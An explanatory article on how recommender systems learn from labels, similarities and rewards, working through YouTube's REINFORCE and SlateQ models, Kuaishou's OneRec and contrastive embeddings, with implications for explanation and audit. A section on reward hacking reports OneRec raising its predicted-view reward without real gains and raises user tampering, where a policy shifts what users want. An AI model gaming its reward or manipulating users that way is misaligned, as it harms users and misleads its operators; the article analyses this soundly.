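# Explaining and auditing recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning or unsupervised methods

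## Three ways a recommender can learn: from labels, similarities and rewards

A recommender system is software that picks a few items from a large stock to show a particular person. The items may be videos, posts, songs, products or news stories, and the person has usually not typed a query. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, trace modern recommenders to the collaborative filtering systems of the 1990s. Most recommenders still work by finding patterns across users, such as which items the same people tend to like.

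Nearly all large recommenders learn from data, but they learn different things. Some predict a recorded response, such as a click, and rank items by that prediction. Others place users and items close together or far apart according to patterns in the data that nobody has labelled. Others learn which choices bring a numerical reward, which may arrive several recommendations later. Anyone who wants to tell a user why a video appeared, measure whether a feed does harm, or check a platform from outside needs to know which method is in use, because each method determines a video's place in the feed differently.

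### From a billion items to one screen

A platform has too many items to examine each one closely every time someone opens the app. Stray and colleagues, who include engineers at large platforms, describe the usual solution as a series of steps. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. Retrieval, also called candidate generation, narrows possibly billions of items to a few hundred or a few thousand that might suit the user. Ranking scores each of these candidates and selects those with the highest scores. Many systems then re-rank the selected items by comparing them with one another, so that the feed does not keep showing the same topic or source.

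Recommenders separate retrieval from ranking mainly to save computation. Another reason is that a ranker learns only from items that earlier stages had already found relevant (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026, *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*), so its scores are a poor guide to the rest of the catalogue.

The code that X (2026) published for its "For You" feed works this way. One store supplies posts from accounts the user follows. To find posts from other accounts, one neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, another does the same for each post, and the system retrieves the posts whose lists best match the user's. A larger network then predicts how likely the user is to take each of fifteen actions on every candidate post, including liking, replying, blocking and reporting. The ranking score is a weighted sum of those probabilities, with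 negative weights on blocks, mutes and reports. The system therefore uses similarity to select posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, and ranks all candidates mostly by predicted responses.

Reinforcement learning, which learns from rewards, can be used at any of these stages or to train a single model that does the work of several. *TGR* (2026), a paper by an industrial team, describes attempts to replace the decision stages with one generative model, which writes a short code for the item it recommends, much as a language model writes a word. But the old pipeline has been hard to replace. In *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026), Chen, Yang and colleagues surveyed generative recommenders trained with reward- or preference-based methods and found that those at Taobao, Tmall, JD and Pinterest serve as the retrieval stage. In the papers that gave a figure, the model passed between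 100 and 1,500 candidates to a separate ranker.

### Predicting a recorded response

Supervised learning fits a model to examples with known answers, called labels. In a recommender, each example consists of a user, an item and a context, such as the time of day or the video now playing, and the label is what the user did. After training on enough examples, the model can predict the probability of an action for a user and item that did not appear together in the training data, and the recommender ranks items by these predictions.

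Suppose there is one free place on the screen and three candidates for it, A, B and C. The model gives this user a 0.6 chance of clicking A, 0.4 for B and 0.3 for C. A supervised ranker picks A. The score estimates how likely the user is to click an item now. It doesn't reflect what the user does afterwards unless the label includes that.

Systems such as X's predict many responses at once, such as likes and replies, and the weights given to those responses matter as much as the predictions. The company decides how many likes one reply counts for. Data about the user cannot settle that choice, and an explanation that mentions only the predictions leaves it out.

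The word "label" can be misleading. *Contrastive Self-supervised Learning in Recommender Systems* (Jing, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes supervised learning as training with manually annotated labels, yet it also counts records of users' interactions as labelled data, though nobody annotated them. A click records an action but doesn't show whether the person was glad of it afterwards. Stray and colleagues define engagement, the usual name for clicks, likes, viewing time and similar signals, as behaviour in normal use that people *think* correlates with value to the user, the platform or someone else. They note that if older people read more slowly, a system that treats reading time as a sign of satisfaction will overestimate how satisfied they are.

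### Placing users and items by similarity

Unsupervised learning looks for structure in unlabeled data. A simple example is sorting songs into clusters. In recommenders, it usually produces embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent users or items. The closer two lists are, the more similar the things they represent are taken to be.

Much of this work now uses self-supervised learning, in which the training targets come from the data itself. For example, an engineer can hide one song in a listening history and train a model to fill the gap. In contrastive learning, the engineer makes two slightly altered copies of the same history and trains the model to give them nearly equal embeddings while pushing the embeddings of different histories apart. Jing and colleagues class self-supervised learning as a branch of unsupervised learning because no person writes the labels, but they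 add that the training works the same way as supervised training. *Self-Supervised Learning for Recommender Systems* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2022) uses a narrower definition, under which a recommender counts as self-supervised only if it trains on altered copies of the raw data and the invented task is there to help the recommendation task.

In the three-item example, the user's embedding is (0.8, 0.6), and the items' embeddings are (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (0.6, 0.8) for C. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but the arithmetic is the same. The common measure of closeness is the dot product, which multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results.

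- A: 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.80
- B: 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.60
- C: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96

Similarity picks C, the item with the *lowest* chance of a click. There is no contradiction in that. C might be just the sort of thing this user goes for and have a dull title, or the user might have seen something very like it an hour ago. The 0.96 is not a probability of anything. It says that C lies near the user in a space whose directions came out of training, and those directions need not have names. (All four lists here have length 1, so the dot product depends only on the angle between them. Where lengths differ, an item can also score highly because its list is long.)

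### Choosing for reward over time

Reinforcement learning treats recommendation as a series of decisions, each of which may affect the next. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems*, set out the standard vocabulary. The *state* is what the system has to go on at a given moment, typically the user's history. An *action* is the recommendation of an item. After the action comes a *reward*, a number that engineers compute from the user's response, and the user moves to a new state. The *policy* is the rule that gives each item's probability of being recommended in a given state. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the *return*, the sum of present and later rewards:

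G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the current recommendation, r₂ the reward for the next, and so on. The *discount factor* γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks rewards more the later they arrive.

Matveev and colleagues give the example of a music feed that plays one track after another. The state is the listener's history, including tracks the listener searched for. The action is the choice of a track. The reward is 1 for a like plus a tenth of the fraction of the track that the listener heard, for a maximum of 1.1. They add up rewards over an unbroken run of recommended tracks with a discount factor of 0.9, so a like ten tracks from now counts about a third as much as a like on the current track.

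Suppose a click on A, B or C earns a reward of 1, so the expected immediate reward equals the chance of a click. Suppose also that the expected later rewards, counted from the next recommendation onwards, are 0.5 after A, 1.0 after B and 0.6 after C. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expected return for A is 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.05. The expected returns for B and C are 1.30 and 0.84, so a policy trained to maximise return picks B.

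| Item | Click chance | Expected later reward | Total at discount 0.9 | Similarity to user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.6** | 0.5 | 1.05 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.4 | 1.0 | **1.30** | 0.60 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.84 | **0.96** |

Two features of B's win will matter for explanation. First, it depends on the discount factor. At γ = 0 later rewards don't count, and the policy picks A, as the supervised ranker does. A and B tie at γ = 0.4, and B leads above that, even though nothing about the user has changed. Second, the 1.0 depends on the system's later choices as well as on B. It is the expected reward after showing B, given everything the system would go on to show, so it could change even if B and the user stayed the same.

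Earlier stages of the pipeline can change these results. Suppose that retrieval works by similarity and passes on only the two best matches, C and A. B never reaches the ranker, and a ranker with a discount of 0.9 then shows A, which scores 1.05 against C's 0.84. A full explanation of why A appeared would have to mention that retrieval had dropped B.

### Where the classes blur

Next-item prediction, the most common training task in current recommenders, can be described as supervised or self-supervised. The model receives a user's history up to some point and learns to predict the next item. That item is a recorded action, which makes it a label, but it is also the next entry in the data, which is how self-supervised learning gets its targets. *Accelerating Generative Recommendation via Simple Categorical User Sequence Compression* (2026) uses a contrastive loss for this task, which raises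 the score of the true next item's embedding relative to those of randomly sampled items. Yu and colleagues accept that contrastive learning can be supervised or unsupervised. For someone trying to explain a recommendation, the choice of term probably matters less than the fact that the model was trained to predict past behaviour.

The line between supervised and reward-based systems is also blurred, because each can use methods from the other. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) at Pinterest wanted recommendations that increase later engagement, but judged reinforcement learning hard to run across many parts of the app. Instead, they took recorded sessions and added up the saves, downloads and screenshots that followed each recommendation, giving less weight to more distant ones. They then trained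 their existing ranking models to predict signals of this kind, and the ranker adds a weighted version of these predictions to its predictions of immediate engagement. In an online test of the signals from downloads and screenshots, the number of sessions with at least one meaningful action rose by 0.36%. The gain is small, but Pinterest has since deployed the method in its home feed, search, related items and notifications. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, their evidence that deeper sessions bring people back is correlational.

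In the example, a supervised model whose label was "click plus 0.9 times later reward" would rank B first without any reinforcement learning. But it would have no way to plan its own later choices, because the later rewards in its labels are the ones that followed under whatever system was running when the data was collected.

Many systems that use reinforcement learning do not aim at long-term reward. In the common set-up that Chen and colleagues study, the model proposes sixteen candidates and the reward is 1 for the one that matches the user's recorded next item. This is still next-item prediction, except that when the recorded item is among the sixteen, training pushes the other fifteen down, including items the user might have enjoyed. On a dataset of office products this improved the first ten results, but the share of test cases whose true next item was in the top 500 fell from 52.8%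 to 47.7%. In Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models*, the reward comes from a fixed model that scores each generated item. Matveev and colleagues likewise observe that OneRec, the generative recommender of the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, uses reinforcement learning to align it with a ranking model, not to pursue long-term reward. *Gryphon-v2* (2026), which reviews deployed systems of this type, finds rewards that come from learned preference models, users' direct feedback and hand-written functions. Knowing that a platform "uses reinforcement learning" therefore tells one little without also knowing what the reward is and how far ahead it counts.

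It is still uncertain how much looking ahead improves recommendations in practice. Matveev and colleagues trained three versions of their music retriever with the same data and amount of computing. The reward-trained version had an estimated return of 0.631 per session, compared with 0.605 for next-item prediction and 0.618 for a supervised version trained only on tracks people had liked or played to the end. These are offline estimates that depend partly on a model of how listeners respond, and no live test has confirmed them yet. The team also tried simulating several possible continuations before each choice and taking the most promising one. With enough simulations, the supervised version slightly outperformed the reward-trained one, although the same listener model was used both to make the choices and to evaluate them. If the result holds up, a recommender can look ahead when choosing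 items without having been trained to do so.

### Explanation, harm and audit

A *faithful explanation* gives the actual cause of the recommendation, so changing that cause would change the result. In the example, "B tends to lead to more activity later" is faithful to the reward-trained policy because reducing B's later reward from 1.0 to 0.7 would lower B's total to 1.03, below A's.

A *plausible explanation* is one that users find convincing, whether or not it is faithful. "We thought you would click on this" sounds right for almost any item, but it cannot be the reason the recommender chose B over A, because A was more likely to be clicked.

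*Sequence-level harm* comes from a series of recommendations rather than any single item. For example, a viewer with an eating disorder may be unaffected by one dieting video but greatly harmed by fifty in an evening. A ranker that scores items one at a time doesn't measure this combined effect, which is why Stray and colleagues treat diversity as a property of sets of items.

In an *external audit*, people outside the company, such as researchers or a regulator, compare what a recommender does with a legal duty, a public claim or a suspected risk. Chris Meserole argues in Brookings' *How do recommender systems work on digital platforms?* that these auditors can learn little from code and trained weights, since Facebook's news feed model alone had 12 trillion parameters, and that they need to see what the system shows to given users in response to given inputs. Outputs are not always enough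 either, because the policy in the example shows B at a discount of both 0.5 and 0.9, and an auditor who saw only B could not tell how far ahead the system was optimizing.

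## How reward-trained recommenders choose items

A reward-trained recommender usually learns from records of what earlier systems showed people and what those people did next. YouTube's engineers published one such system in late 2018, and Kuaishou published another, OneRec, in 2025. The two systems share much of their mathematics but differ in what they reward and how far into the future they count rewards.

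### A next-item loss with two weights

Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2019), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, adapted a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, REINFORCE, to YouTube's catalogue of millions of videos. Its central formula needs only a little calculus. Take one user state and the items A, B and C from the earlier example. The policy shows them with probabilities π(A), π(B) and π(C), which depend on the model's adjustable numbers, θ. If R(a) is the expected return after showing item a, the average return is

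J = π(A)R(A) + π(B)R(B) + π(C)R(C)

Training moves θ in the direction that raises J fastest, which is the gradient of J, written ∇J. Because ∇π(a) equals π(a)∇log π(a), and taking the returns as given for the moment,

∇J = Σ π(a) × R(a) × ∇log π(a)

where Σ adds up the terms for all items. This is an average over the items that the policy itself would show. An engineer can estimate it by letting the policy run, noting the return that follows each recommendation, and averaging R(a)∇log π(a). In a sequence of recommendations, every step contributes a term like this, with R standing for the return from that step onwards. The probabilities that describe how users move from one state to the next drop out, since they don't depend on θ. The method therefore needs no model of how recommendations affect the user.

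It does need data from the policy in training, and that is a problem for a recommender. Researchers in reinforcement learning have traditionally owned a simulator and could generate millions of trials at almost no cost, as Rawat (2026) observes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*. YouTube can only find out what a video earns by showing it to a real person. Chen and colleagues therefore trained on logs, where the choices came from a *logging policy*: the earlier policy, or mixture of policies, whose recommendations produced the recorded data. Call its probabilities β(a). Multiplying and dividing each term by β(a) turns the formula into an average over the logged items:

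∇J = Σ β(a) × [π(a)/β(a)] × R(a) × ∇log π(a)

Supervised next-item training raises log π(a) for each recorded item a, so each record contributes the gradient ∇log π(a). REINFORCE on logged data multiplies this gradient by the return that followed and by an *importance weight*, which is the new policy's probability of choosing the item divided by the logging policy's. If both factors equal 1, the two methods make identical updates.

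YouTube's model summarises a user's history as a list of numbers. The larger the dot product between that list and a video's embedding, the more likely the model is to recommend the video. The system finds candidates by searching for the embeddings nearest to the list. The reward affects which numbers the model learns to put in these lists, but an engineer who looked only at the running system would see similarity matching.

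### Correcting for what the old system showed

Suppose the logging policy showed A 70% of the time, B 10% and C 20%, and their expected returns are 1.05, 1.30 and 0.84, as in the earlier example. If training weights each record by its return alone, the new policy converges to probabilities proportional to return times logging probability. It then shows A 71% of the time, B 13% and C 16%, which is close to the logging policy even though B has the highest expected return.

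The importance weight fixes this by making B's rare records count for more. If the new policy currently gives each item a probability of one third, a record of B has a weight of 3.3 and a record of A has a weight of 0.48. Training then moves towards always showing B, whichever item the logging policy favoured, as long as that policy sometimes showed B.

Chen and colleagues tested the correction in a simulation with ten items, whose rewards ran from 1 to 10, and a logging policy that chose low-reward items more often. By their formula, a policy trained without the correction ends up choosing the best item 4.5% of the time, the same as the worst item. The policy trained with the correction converged on the best item.

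YouTube's engineers needed β to use the correction, but they did not know it because several recommenders had contributed to the log, some of them outside the team's control. They trained a second output of the same network to predict which video that mix of recommenders would show, and used the prediction as β. Errors in this estimate make the correction less accurate.

### The bias YouTube accepted

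An exact correction must also include the ratios for all later recommendations, because the return after B depends on everything the system shows afterwards. The full weight multiplies all these ratios and adjusts for how often each policy brings users to this state. Such a product is unstable. Ten ratios of 2 multiply to 1,024, and ten ratios of one half multiply to about 0.001, so a few records can dominate the training.

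The YouTube team kept only the ratio for the current recommendation. This makes the gradient slightly biased but much less noisy, and the team cites a proof that the resulting harm is limited by how much the two policies differ. As with the supervised labels described earlier, the later reward credited to B is the reward that followed when the *old* system chose the next videos. YouTube retrained its model continuously on data less than a day old, which keeps the old and new systems closer together.

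A single ratio can still be very large, so the team capped it at about 20. When they raised the cap to about 148, viewing time fell by 0.52%. They suspect that the policy had relied too heavily on a few logged choices that happened to have high rewards. This result fits Rawat's more general point that small implementation choices can determine whether reinforcement learning works at all.

### Filling a page, and the live results

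YouTube shows several videos at once, whereas a policy that maximises the return from one choice puts nearly all its probability on one video. The *top-K correction* deals with this by asking how likely a video is to appear anywhere among K draws from the policy. That probability is 1 − (1 − π)^K. Substituting it for π in the gradient adds a third weight:

K × (1 − π)^(K−1)

With K = 16, the weight is 13.8 for a video that the policy picks 1% of the time, 3.3 at 10%, and 0.08 at 30%. A video at 30% already has a 99.7% chance of appearing on the page, so training almost stops raising its probability, which lets other videos gain. The derivation assumes that a user interacts with at most one video on the page, and that a video's return doesn't depend on its neighbours. The second assumption rules out any effect that several similar videos have together but none has alone.

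In the live system, a recommended video received zero reward if the user didn't click it, and the return was the sum of rewards over 4 to 10 hours. Chen and colleagues then tested their changes one after another.

- Correcting for the logging policy produced no significant change in viewing time. The number of videos viewed rose by 0.53%, and the share of candidates from outside the most-recommended videos nearly tripled.
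- Adding the top-K correction raised viewing time by 0.85% and lowered the number of videos viewed by 0.16%. In a later test, going back to K = 1 cost 0.66% of viewing time.
- Letting the policy sample some less likely videos for 5% of users, and training on the results, raised viewing time by 0.07%.

The team took the 0.53% increase in the first test as a sign that users were enjoying themselves more, although the metric does not measure enjoyment. The same metric fell slightly with the top-K correction, which the team adopted.

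These tests also don't show that counting reward over several hours works better than counting only the current click, because the control and the new model used the same reward in each test. The 0.85% gain came from a better way of learning from the several-hour return. The model was also just one of many candidate generators, and a separate ranker decided what people saw.

### SlateQ: estimating the later value directly

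A second Google team, Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), made the missing comparison in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*. They developed SlateQ, which estimates each video's long-term value as the engagement it brings now plus the discounted engagement expected later in the session.

Users see a page of videos, called a *slate*. There are about 10²³ ways to choose ten videos from a thousand, so no system can learn a separate value for each slate. SlateQ calculates a slate's value from the values of its videos, weighting each by the chance that the user picks it from that slate. If a user has a 30% chance of picking a video worth 10 and a 20% chance of picking one worth 20, and otherwise picks nothing, the slate is worth 3 + 4 = 7.

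For the live experiment on YouTube's homepage, the team learned these values with SARSA, which moves the estimate for each step towards the reward that followed plus the discounted estimate for the next recorded step. The values therefore describe what happens under the system already running, and using them to choose slates gives one round of improvement on that system. Ie and colleagues report significant gains in engagement over *myopic* recommenders, which consider only the immediate response.

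### OneRec: a second model supplies the reward

OneRec recommends a video by generating its semantic ID, a short sequence of codes that stands for the video. Zhou, Deng and colleagues (*OneRec Technical Report*, 2025) first trained it to predict the next item in logs from Kuaishou's older pipeline. They argue that such a model cannot outperform the pipeline it imitates, so they added reinforcement learning on recommendations that OneRec generates itself. OneRec generates hundreds of these for one person during training, and users never respond to most of them, so a second neural network has to supply the reward.

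This network outputs a *preference score*, or P-Score. It predicts several responses, including clicks, long views and likes, and combines the signals behind those predictions with information about the user and the video to produce a single number. It learns to do this by fitting the records of all these responses at once. Traditional systems added up separate predictions using hand-tuned weights that were the same for everyone, whereas the P-Score can combine them differently for each user. Engineers still decide how much each response counts when they train the P-Score, so the company's judgement about how much a comment should count is now part of the reward model.

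The score is about one user and one video at one moment. It has no term for what the user does an hour later.

For each user in the training sample, OneRec generates a group of videos and the reward model scores each one. A video's *advantage* is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four videos score 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6. The average is 0.35 and the standard deviation is 0.15, so the advantages are −1.0, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67. Training makes the fourth video more likely and the other three less likely, although the user might have enjoyed any of them. Doubling all four scores would leave the advantages unchanged, so a user who likes almost nothing can produce the same update as one who likes almost everything.

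The advantage replaces the return in the earlier formula. The importance weight remains, as the ratio of the current model's probability to that of the slightly older version that generated the group. In the usual version of this method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), this ratio can grow very large for videos with negative advantages, and one such video can destabilise the whole model. OneRec's *early clipping* prevents this by raising the older probability in the denominator where necessary, so that the ratio stays just above the normal limit. The model still learns to avoid the video, but in smaller steps.

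Reinforcement learning also made the model generate invalid code sequences far more often than the pre-trained model did, with more than half matching no video. There are far more possible sequences than videos, and supervised training had taught the model to generate mostly valid ones. Zhou and colleagues attribute the problem to a squeezing effect, in which lowering the probability of below-average videos concentrates probability on the sequence that was already most likely and leaves the other valid sequences as unlikely as the invalid ones.

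Adding a *format reward* raised the share of valid sequences to 95%. From the 128 sequences generated for a user, training picked five at random, gave each valid one an advantage of 1 and ignored the rest. Another version picked the five most probable sequences. Those five soon became 100% valid, but validity across all 128 rose and then fell, because the model had learned to produce valid sequences only among the most probable ones, where they were rewarded.

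### What the choice of reward did to viewing

To find good training settings, Zhou and colleagues first used a simpler reward, the predicted probability that the user views the video. Compared with the old pipeline, OneRec with this reward typically raised watch time by 5 to 6% and cut the number of videos viewed by 13 to 15%. Most of the drop in views also appeared in OneRec without reinforcement learning, so the reward was not its main cause.

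| Videos generated per request | Reinforcement learning | Watch time | Time in app | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | without | +1.62% | −0.10% | −4.18% |
| 32 | with | +3.17% | +0.39% | −9.87% |
| 128 | without | +4.61% | +1.11% | −12.75% |
| 128 | with | +5.22% | +1.49% | −15.06% |
| 512 | without | +6.32% | +1.66% | −15.54% |
| 512 | with | +5.88% | +1.75% | −13.88% |

All the figures are changes from the old pipeline. With 32 videos per request, reinforcement learning more than doubled the fall in views. With 512, the number Kuaishou uses in production, reinforcement learning recovered some of the lost views and slightly lowered watch time.

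Adding the P-Score reward to OneRec raised watch time by 0.21%, time in the app by 0.26% and videos viewed by 0.17% in the main app. In the Lite version, the increases were 0.71%, 0.22% and 0.35%. The baseline is OneRec without the P-Score reward, so the +0.17% is not comparable with the −13.88% in the table. The results suggest that a reward based on several responses avoids the trade-off that can come from rewarding only one.

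*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) compares different rewards for the same model. With the learned reward model, comments in the main app rose by 15.5% and forwards by 12.0% over the first OneRec. With a reward based on playing time and dislikes, they rose by only 0.9% and 0.8%. Time in the app rose by almost the same amount with the two rewards, 0.27% and 0.30%. The two versions also trained on different videos, one on its own proposals and the other on videos users had seen. Even so, a company that measured only time in the app would miss the difference in commenting and sharing.

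The reward can also reflect decisions unrelated to the individual user, which an explanation based on the user's own history would miss. Zhou and colleagues found that without filtering, OneRec showed many more videos from content farms, which repost and re-cut other material. They reduced the reward for these videos whenever the videos' share of recommendations passed a set limit. Exposure to them fell by 9.59% while watch time stayed stable.

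It is harder to tell how much of OneRec's success is due to reinforcement learning. When the trained model chose videos by itself, time in the main app rose by 0.01% compared with the old pipeline, and likes fell by 2.0%. When the reward model picked the best of OneRec's candidates at recommendation time, time in the app rose by 0.54% and likes by 2.4%. Most of the gain therefore came from using the P-Score as an ordinary ranker. Some of it came from fresher results, because OneRec replaced stored recommendations that Kuaishou had been serving at busy times. The gain was 0.20% compared with a version of the old pipeline that computed every request afresh.

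### Reward hacking

A policy *hacks* its reward when it raises the reward without the improvement that the reward is supposed to measure. When Zhou and colleagues generated training samples with the current model instead of the original pre-trained one, the predicted chance of a view rose by 5.6%, but the gain in time spent in the app only rose from 1.51% to 1.56%. They attributed this to a poorly defined reward and "slight reward hacking".

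OneRec-V2 introduced a reward based on recorded user behaviour. It compares how long a user played a video with how long the same user played earlier videos of similar length, because raw playing time would favour long videos. Videos in the top quarter by this comparison get an advantage of +1, videos the user marked "dislike" get −1, and all others get 0.

This brings the method close to supervised learning. The probability with which the old pipeline chose a video cannot be recovered, so OneRec-V2 substitutes the current model's probability, which makes the ratio 1. For a well-watched video, the advantage is also 1. Both weights in the YouTube formula then equal 1, and the update is exactly next-item training on the videos that people watched longest. For these records, the only parts of reinforcement learning left are choosing which ones to learn from and pushing the model away from disliked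 videos.

Using recorded behaviour as the reward removes one target for reward hacking, since there is no longer a reward model with quirks to exploit. But playing time is only a proxy for satisfaction, and a policy can raise it without satisfying anyone. It might even do so by changing what users want, which is called user tampering. The team's claim that rewards from user feedback can avoid reward hacking therefore seems too strong.

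The new reward may also have reduced views of *cold-start* videos, which are too new to have much data. In a test where OneRec-V2 handled every request from a group of users, these views fell by 44.7% in the main app and 36.7% in the Lite app compared with the first OneRec, while comments in the main app rose by 29.2%. The test compared two whole systems, so the new reward may not be the cause, but nothing in that reward favors new uploads.

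### Longer corrections and narrower retrieval

Two studies from 2026 re-examine the weights in the formula. In one, Matveev and colleagues tested whether YouTube's single ratio was enough for their music retriever by multiplying together the ratios for up to fifteen steps. The estimated return per session was 0.613 with no correction, 0.625 with one ratio, 0.631 with ten and 0.630 with fifteen.

The first of these figures is below the 0.618 of the supervised model trained on liked or finished tracks, so training on returns without correction did worse than supervised training. Including future rewards helped only when training also corrected for who had made the choices in the log. However, these offline estimates differ only slightly.

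The other study, *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers*, explains why reinforcement learning pushed good items out of the top 500 in the office-products test described earlier. Chen and colleagues at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Trip.com traced the loss to the negative advantages of the fifteen candidates that weren't the recorded next item. These candidates are the model's best guesses, and similar users often choose them next. Because one network serves all users, penalizing an item for one user also lowers its rank for similar users.

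Their experiments support this account. When they removed the negative advantages, both the loss and the gain at the top of the list disappeared. When they kept only the negative advantages, the share of test cases with the true next item in the top 500 fell by about 20 percentage points. They then added a term that keeps items outside the sampled group in the order supervised training gave them. On office products, this recovered 4.4 of the 5.1 points lost and kept the improvement in the first ten results.

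The catalogues in these experiments are tiny, with 3,459 to 18,357 products. On the other four datasets, the loss at the same depth was 1.5 points or less. OneRec's reward is also less strict, because it scores every candidate and doesn't count an unrecorded video as wrong. But training with it still lowers the probability of candidates that score below the group's average, and this same effect produced the invalid codes. Chen and colleagues also cite a variant of OneRec whose recall collapses unless an extra term keeps the model close to its pre-trained version.

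### Do feeds "use reinforcement learning"?

Some reward-trained video recommenders choose videos to increase the total reward over a session or several hours, while the others choose each video to increase a score for that video alone.

| System | Role | Reward | How far ahead | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube's REINFORCE model | One of many candidate generators | User activity after a click | 4 to 10 hours | In production, with live tests |
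| SlateQ | Scores videos for YouTube's homepage | Engagement | The session | Live experiment |
| OneRec | Generates videos, with or without a final selection by the reward model | P-Score | The current video | About a quarter of requests in Kuaishou's main feeds |
| OneRec-V2 | Generates videos | Playing time and dislikes | The current video | Live tests in the same feeds |
| Matveev and colleagues' retriever | Candidate generator for music | Likes and listening | A run of tracks | Offline only |

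Only the two YouTube systems in this table combine a longer horizon with evidence from real users. The OneRec-V2 paper acknowledges that the system's reward relies on rules linking short-term behaviour to long-term value, and that the model doesn't yet optimise long-term value directly. Matveev and colleagues similarly argue that OxygenREC, another deployed system, learns to agree with its ranker.

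The list is certainly incomplete. Ie and colleagues mention a 2018 account of reinforcement learning in several applications at Facebook, and other companies may use it without publishing. Published uses of reinforcement learning may also never be deployed. Chen and colleagues' table of generative recommenders includes TSGR, a retrieval model at Taobao trained with GRPO, but its developers found the gain from reinforcement learning marginal and did not deploy that part.

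Pinterest's supervised rankers, described earlier, take more account of the future than OneRec does, although only OneRec would count as "using reinforcement learning". The published evidence on how far into the future YouTube's recommenders count rewards dates from 2018 and 2019, and it doesn't establish what the site runs today.

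## How systems learn similarity without labels

YouTube's reward-trained model searches for videos whose embeddings lie near the user's, and OneRec generates codes that come from grouping video embeddings. Both systems therefore depend on which items lie close together. Training determines these positions from the items' content and from records of which items people consumed together, without anyone assigning them by hand.

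### Counting what goes together

The simplest method starts with a table that has one row and one column per item. Each cell holds the number of times two items appear near each other in users' histories. Raw counts favour popular items, so the next step compares each count with what chance would give. For items i and j, the *pointwise mutual information* is

PMI(i, j) = log [ P(i, j) / (P(i) × P(j)) ]

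where P(i, j) is the share of neighbouring pairs made up of i followed by j, and P(i) and P(j) are the items' shares of all plays. Suppose song i makes up 10% of plays and song j 2%. Chance alone would put j after i in 0.2% of pairs. If the log shows 0.8%, the ratio is 4 and the PMI is log 4, or about 1.39. Two hits that each make up 10% of plays and form 1% of pairs get a PMI of 0, although they appear together more often.

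Zhang, Szymanski and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Evaluation of Semantic-ID Tokenizers for Generative Recommendation*, built item embeddings this way. They set negative values to zero and used singular value decomposition to find the best approximation of the table with 256 numbers per item. Two items can end up close without appearing in the same history, if both appear with the same other items. Adding these embeddings to ones made from the items' text raised the share of tests in which the right item reached the top ten. The gains ranged from 2.2% to 63.1% across four datasets and were largest on Yelp, where the text consisted only of business names and categories.

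### Pulling pairs together, pushing the rest apart

Contrastive training gets a similar result by adjusting a neural network. Engineers supply pairs of items that belong together. For an item i and its partner j, the loss is

L = −log [ e^(s(i,j)/τ) / Σₖ e^(s(i,k)/τ) ]

Here, s is the similarity of two embeddings, τ (tau) is a setting called the temperature, and the sum runs over the partner and the other items in the same training batch. The fraction acts as the probability of picking the right partner from the batch. Training lowers the loss by raising that probability.

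Suppose the partner's similarity to i is 0.6, and two other items, X and Y, have similarities of 0.5 and 0.1. At a temperature of 0.1, the three exponentials are 403, 148 and 2.7, so the fraction is 0.73 and the loss is 0.32. The update raises the partner's similarity and lowers the others' in proportion to their exponentials, so X accounts for 98% of the total decrease and Y for 2%. At a temperature of 1, X would account for 60% and Y for 40%.

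A low temperature thus separates i mainly from its closest non-partners. But X counts as a non-partner only because no pair in this batch links it to i, and the same people might enjoy both.

### Two towers and a search for neighbours

X finds posts from accounts a user doesn't follow with a *two-tower* model, which has one network (or tower) for users and another for items. Engineers can train such a model on pairs of a user and an item the user chose. The contrastive loss then pulls each user's vector towards the vectors of the items they chose.

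Engineers can run the item tower once over the whole catalogue and store the resulting embeddings in an index. When someone opens the app, the system runs only the user tower and looks up the item embeddings that have the highest dot products with the user's embedding. Approximate search finds nearly all of them without comparing the user with every item.

To make the search fast, the system computes each item's embedding in advance, without information about the user, so it can compare the user and the item only through a single dot product. This limitation is one reason platforms rerank the search results with a slower model.

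### From a video to three codes

Generative recommenders replace the search with a model that generates an item's semantic ID. *IDs That Mean Something* (Li, Salah and colleagues, 2026) explains that an ordinary ID such as "movie #4200" is arbitrary, so a model can't apply what it learned about one film to a similar new one. Items with similar semantic IDs share codes, and what the model learns about a code applies to every item that has it. Google, Kuaishou and Meta also feed such codes into ordinary rankers.

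The *OneRec Technical Report* describes how Kuaishou makes them:

1. **Content.** The system takes a video's caption, tags, speech transcript, on-screen text, cover image and five evenly spaced frames. A model that handles text and images turns these into 1,280 vectors, and a smaller network compresses them to four vectors of 512 numbers each.
2. **Pairs.** For each user, engineers take a video the user clicked with a positive response. They pair it with whichever of the user's other recent positive clicks is most similar to it in viewing patterns. They add pairs of videos that score highly on a general measure of item-to-item similarity.
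3. **Alignment.** The contrastive loss pulls paired videos together. A second loss trains the vectors so that a language model can reproduce the caption from them, which keeps the embedding tied to the content.
4. **Clustering.** K-means, a standard clustering method, sorts the videos into 8,192 groups around 8,192 centres. The number of a video's group is its first code. The system subtracts the centre from the video's embedding and clusters what is left, the *residual*, in the same way. After a third round, each video has three codes.

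Three codes allow about 550 billion combinations. Examples in the report show why Kuaishou mixes content with behaviour. For a video of floral art, embeddings trained only on behaviour retrieved painting videos. Embeddings of content alone paired different kinds of video because both showed fruit or wine. The team chose these examples, so they show what can go wrong but not how often.

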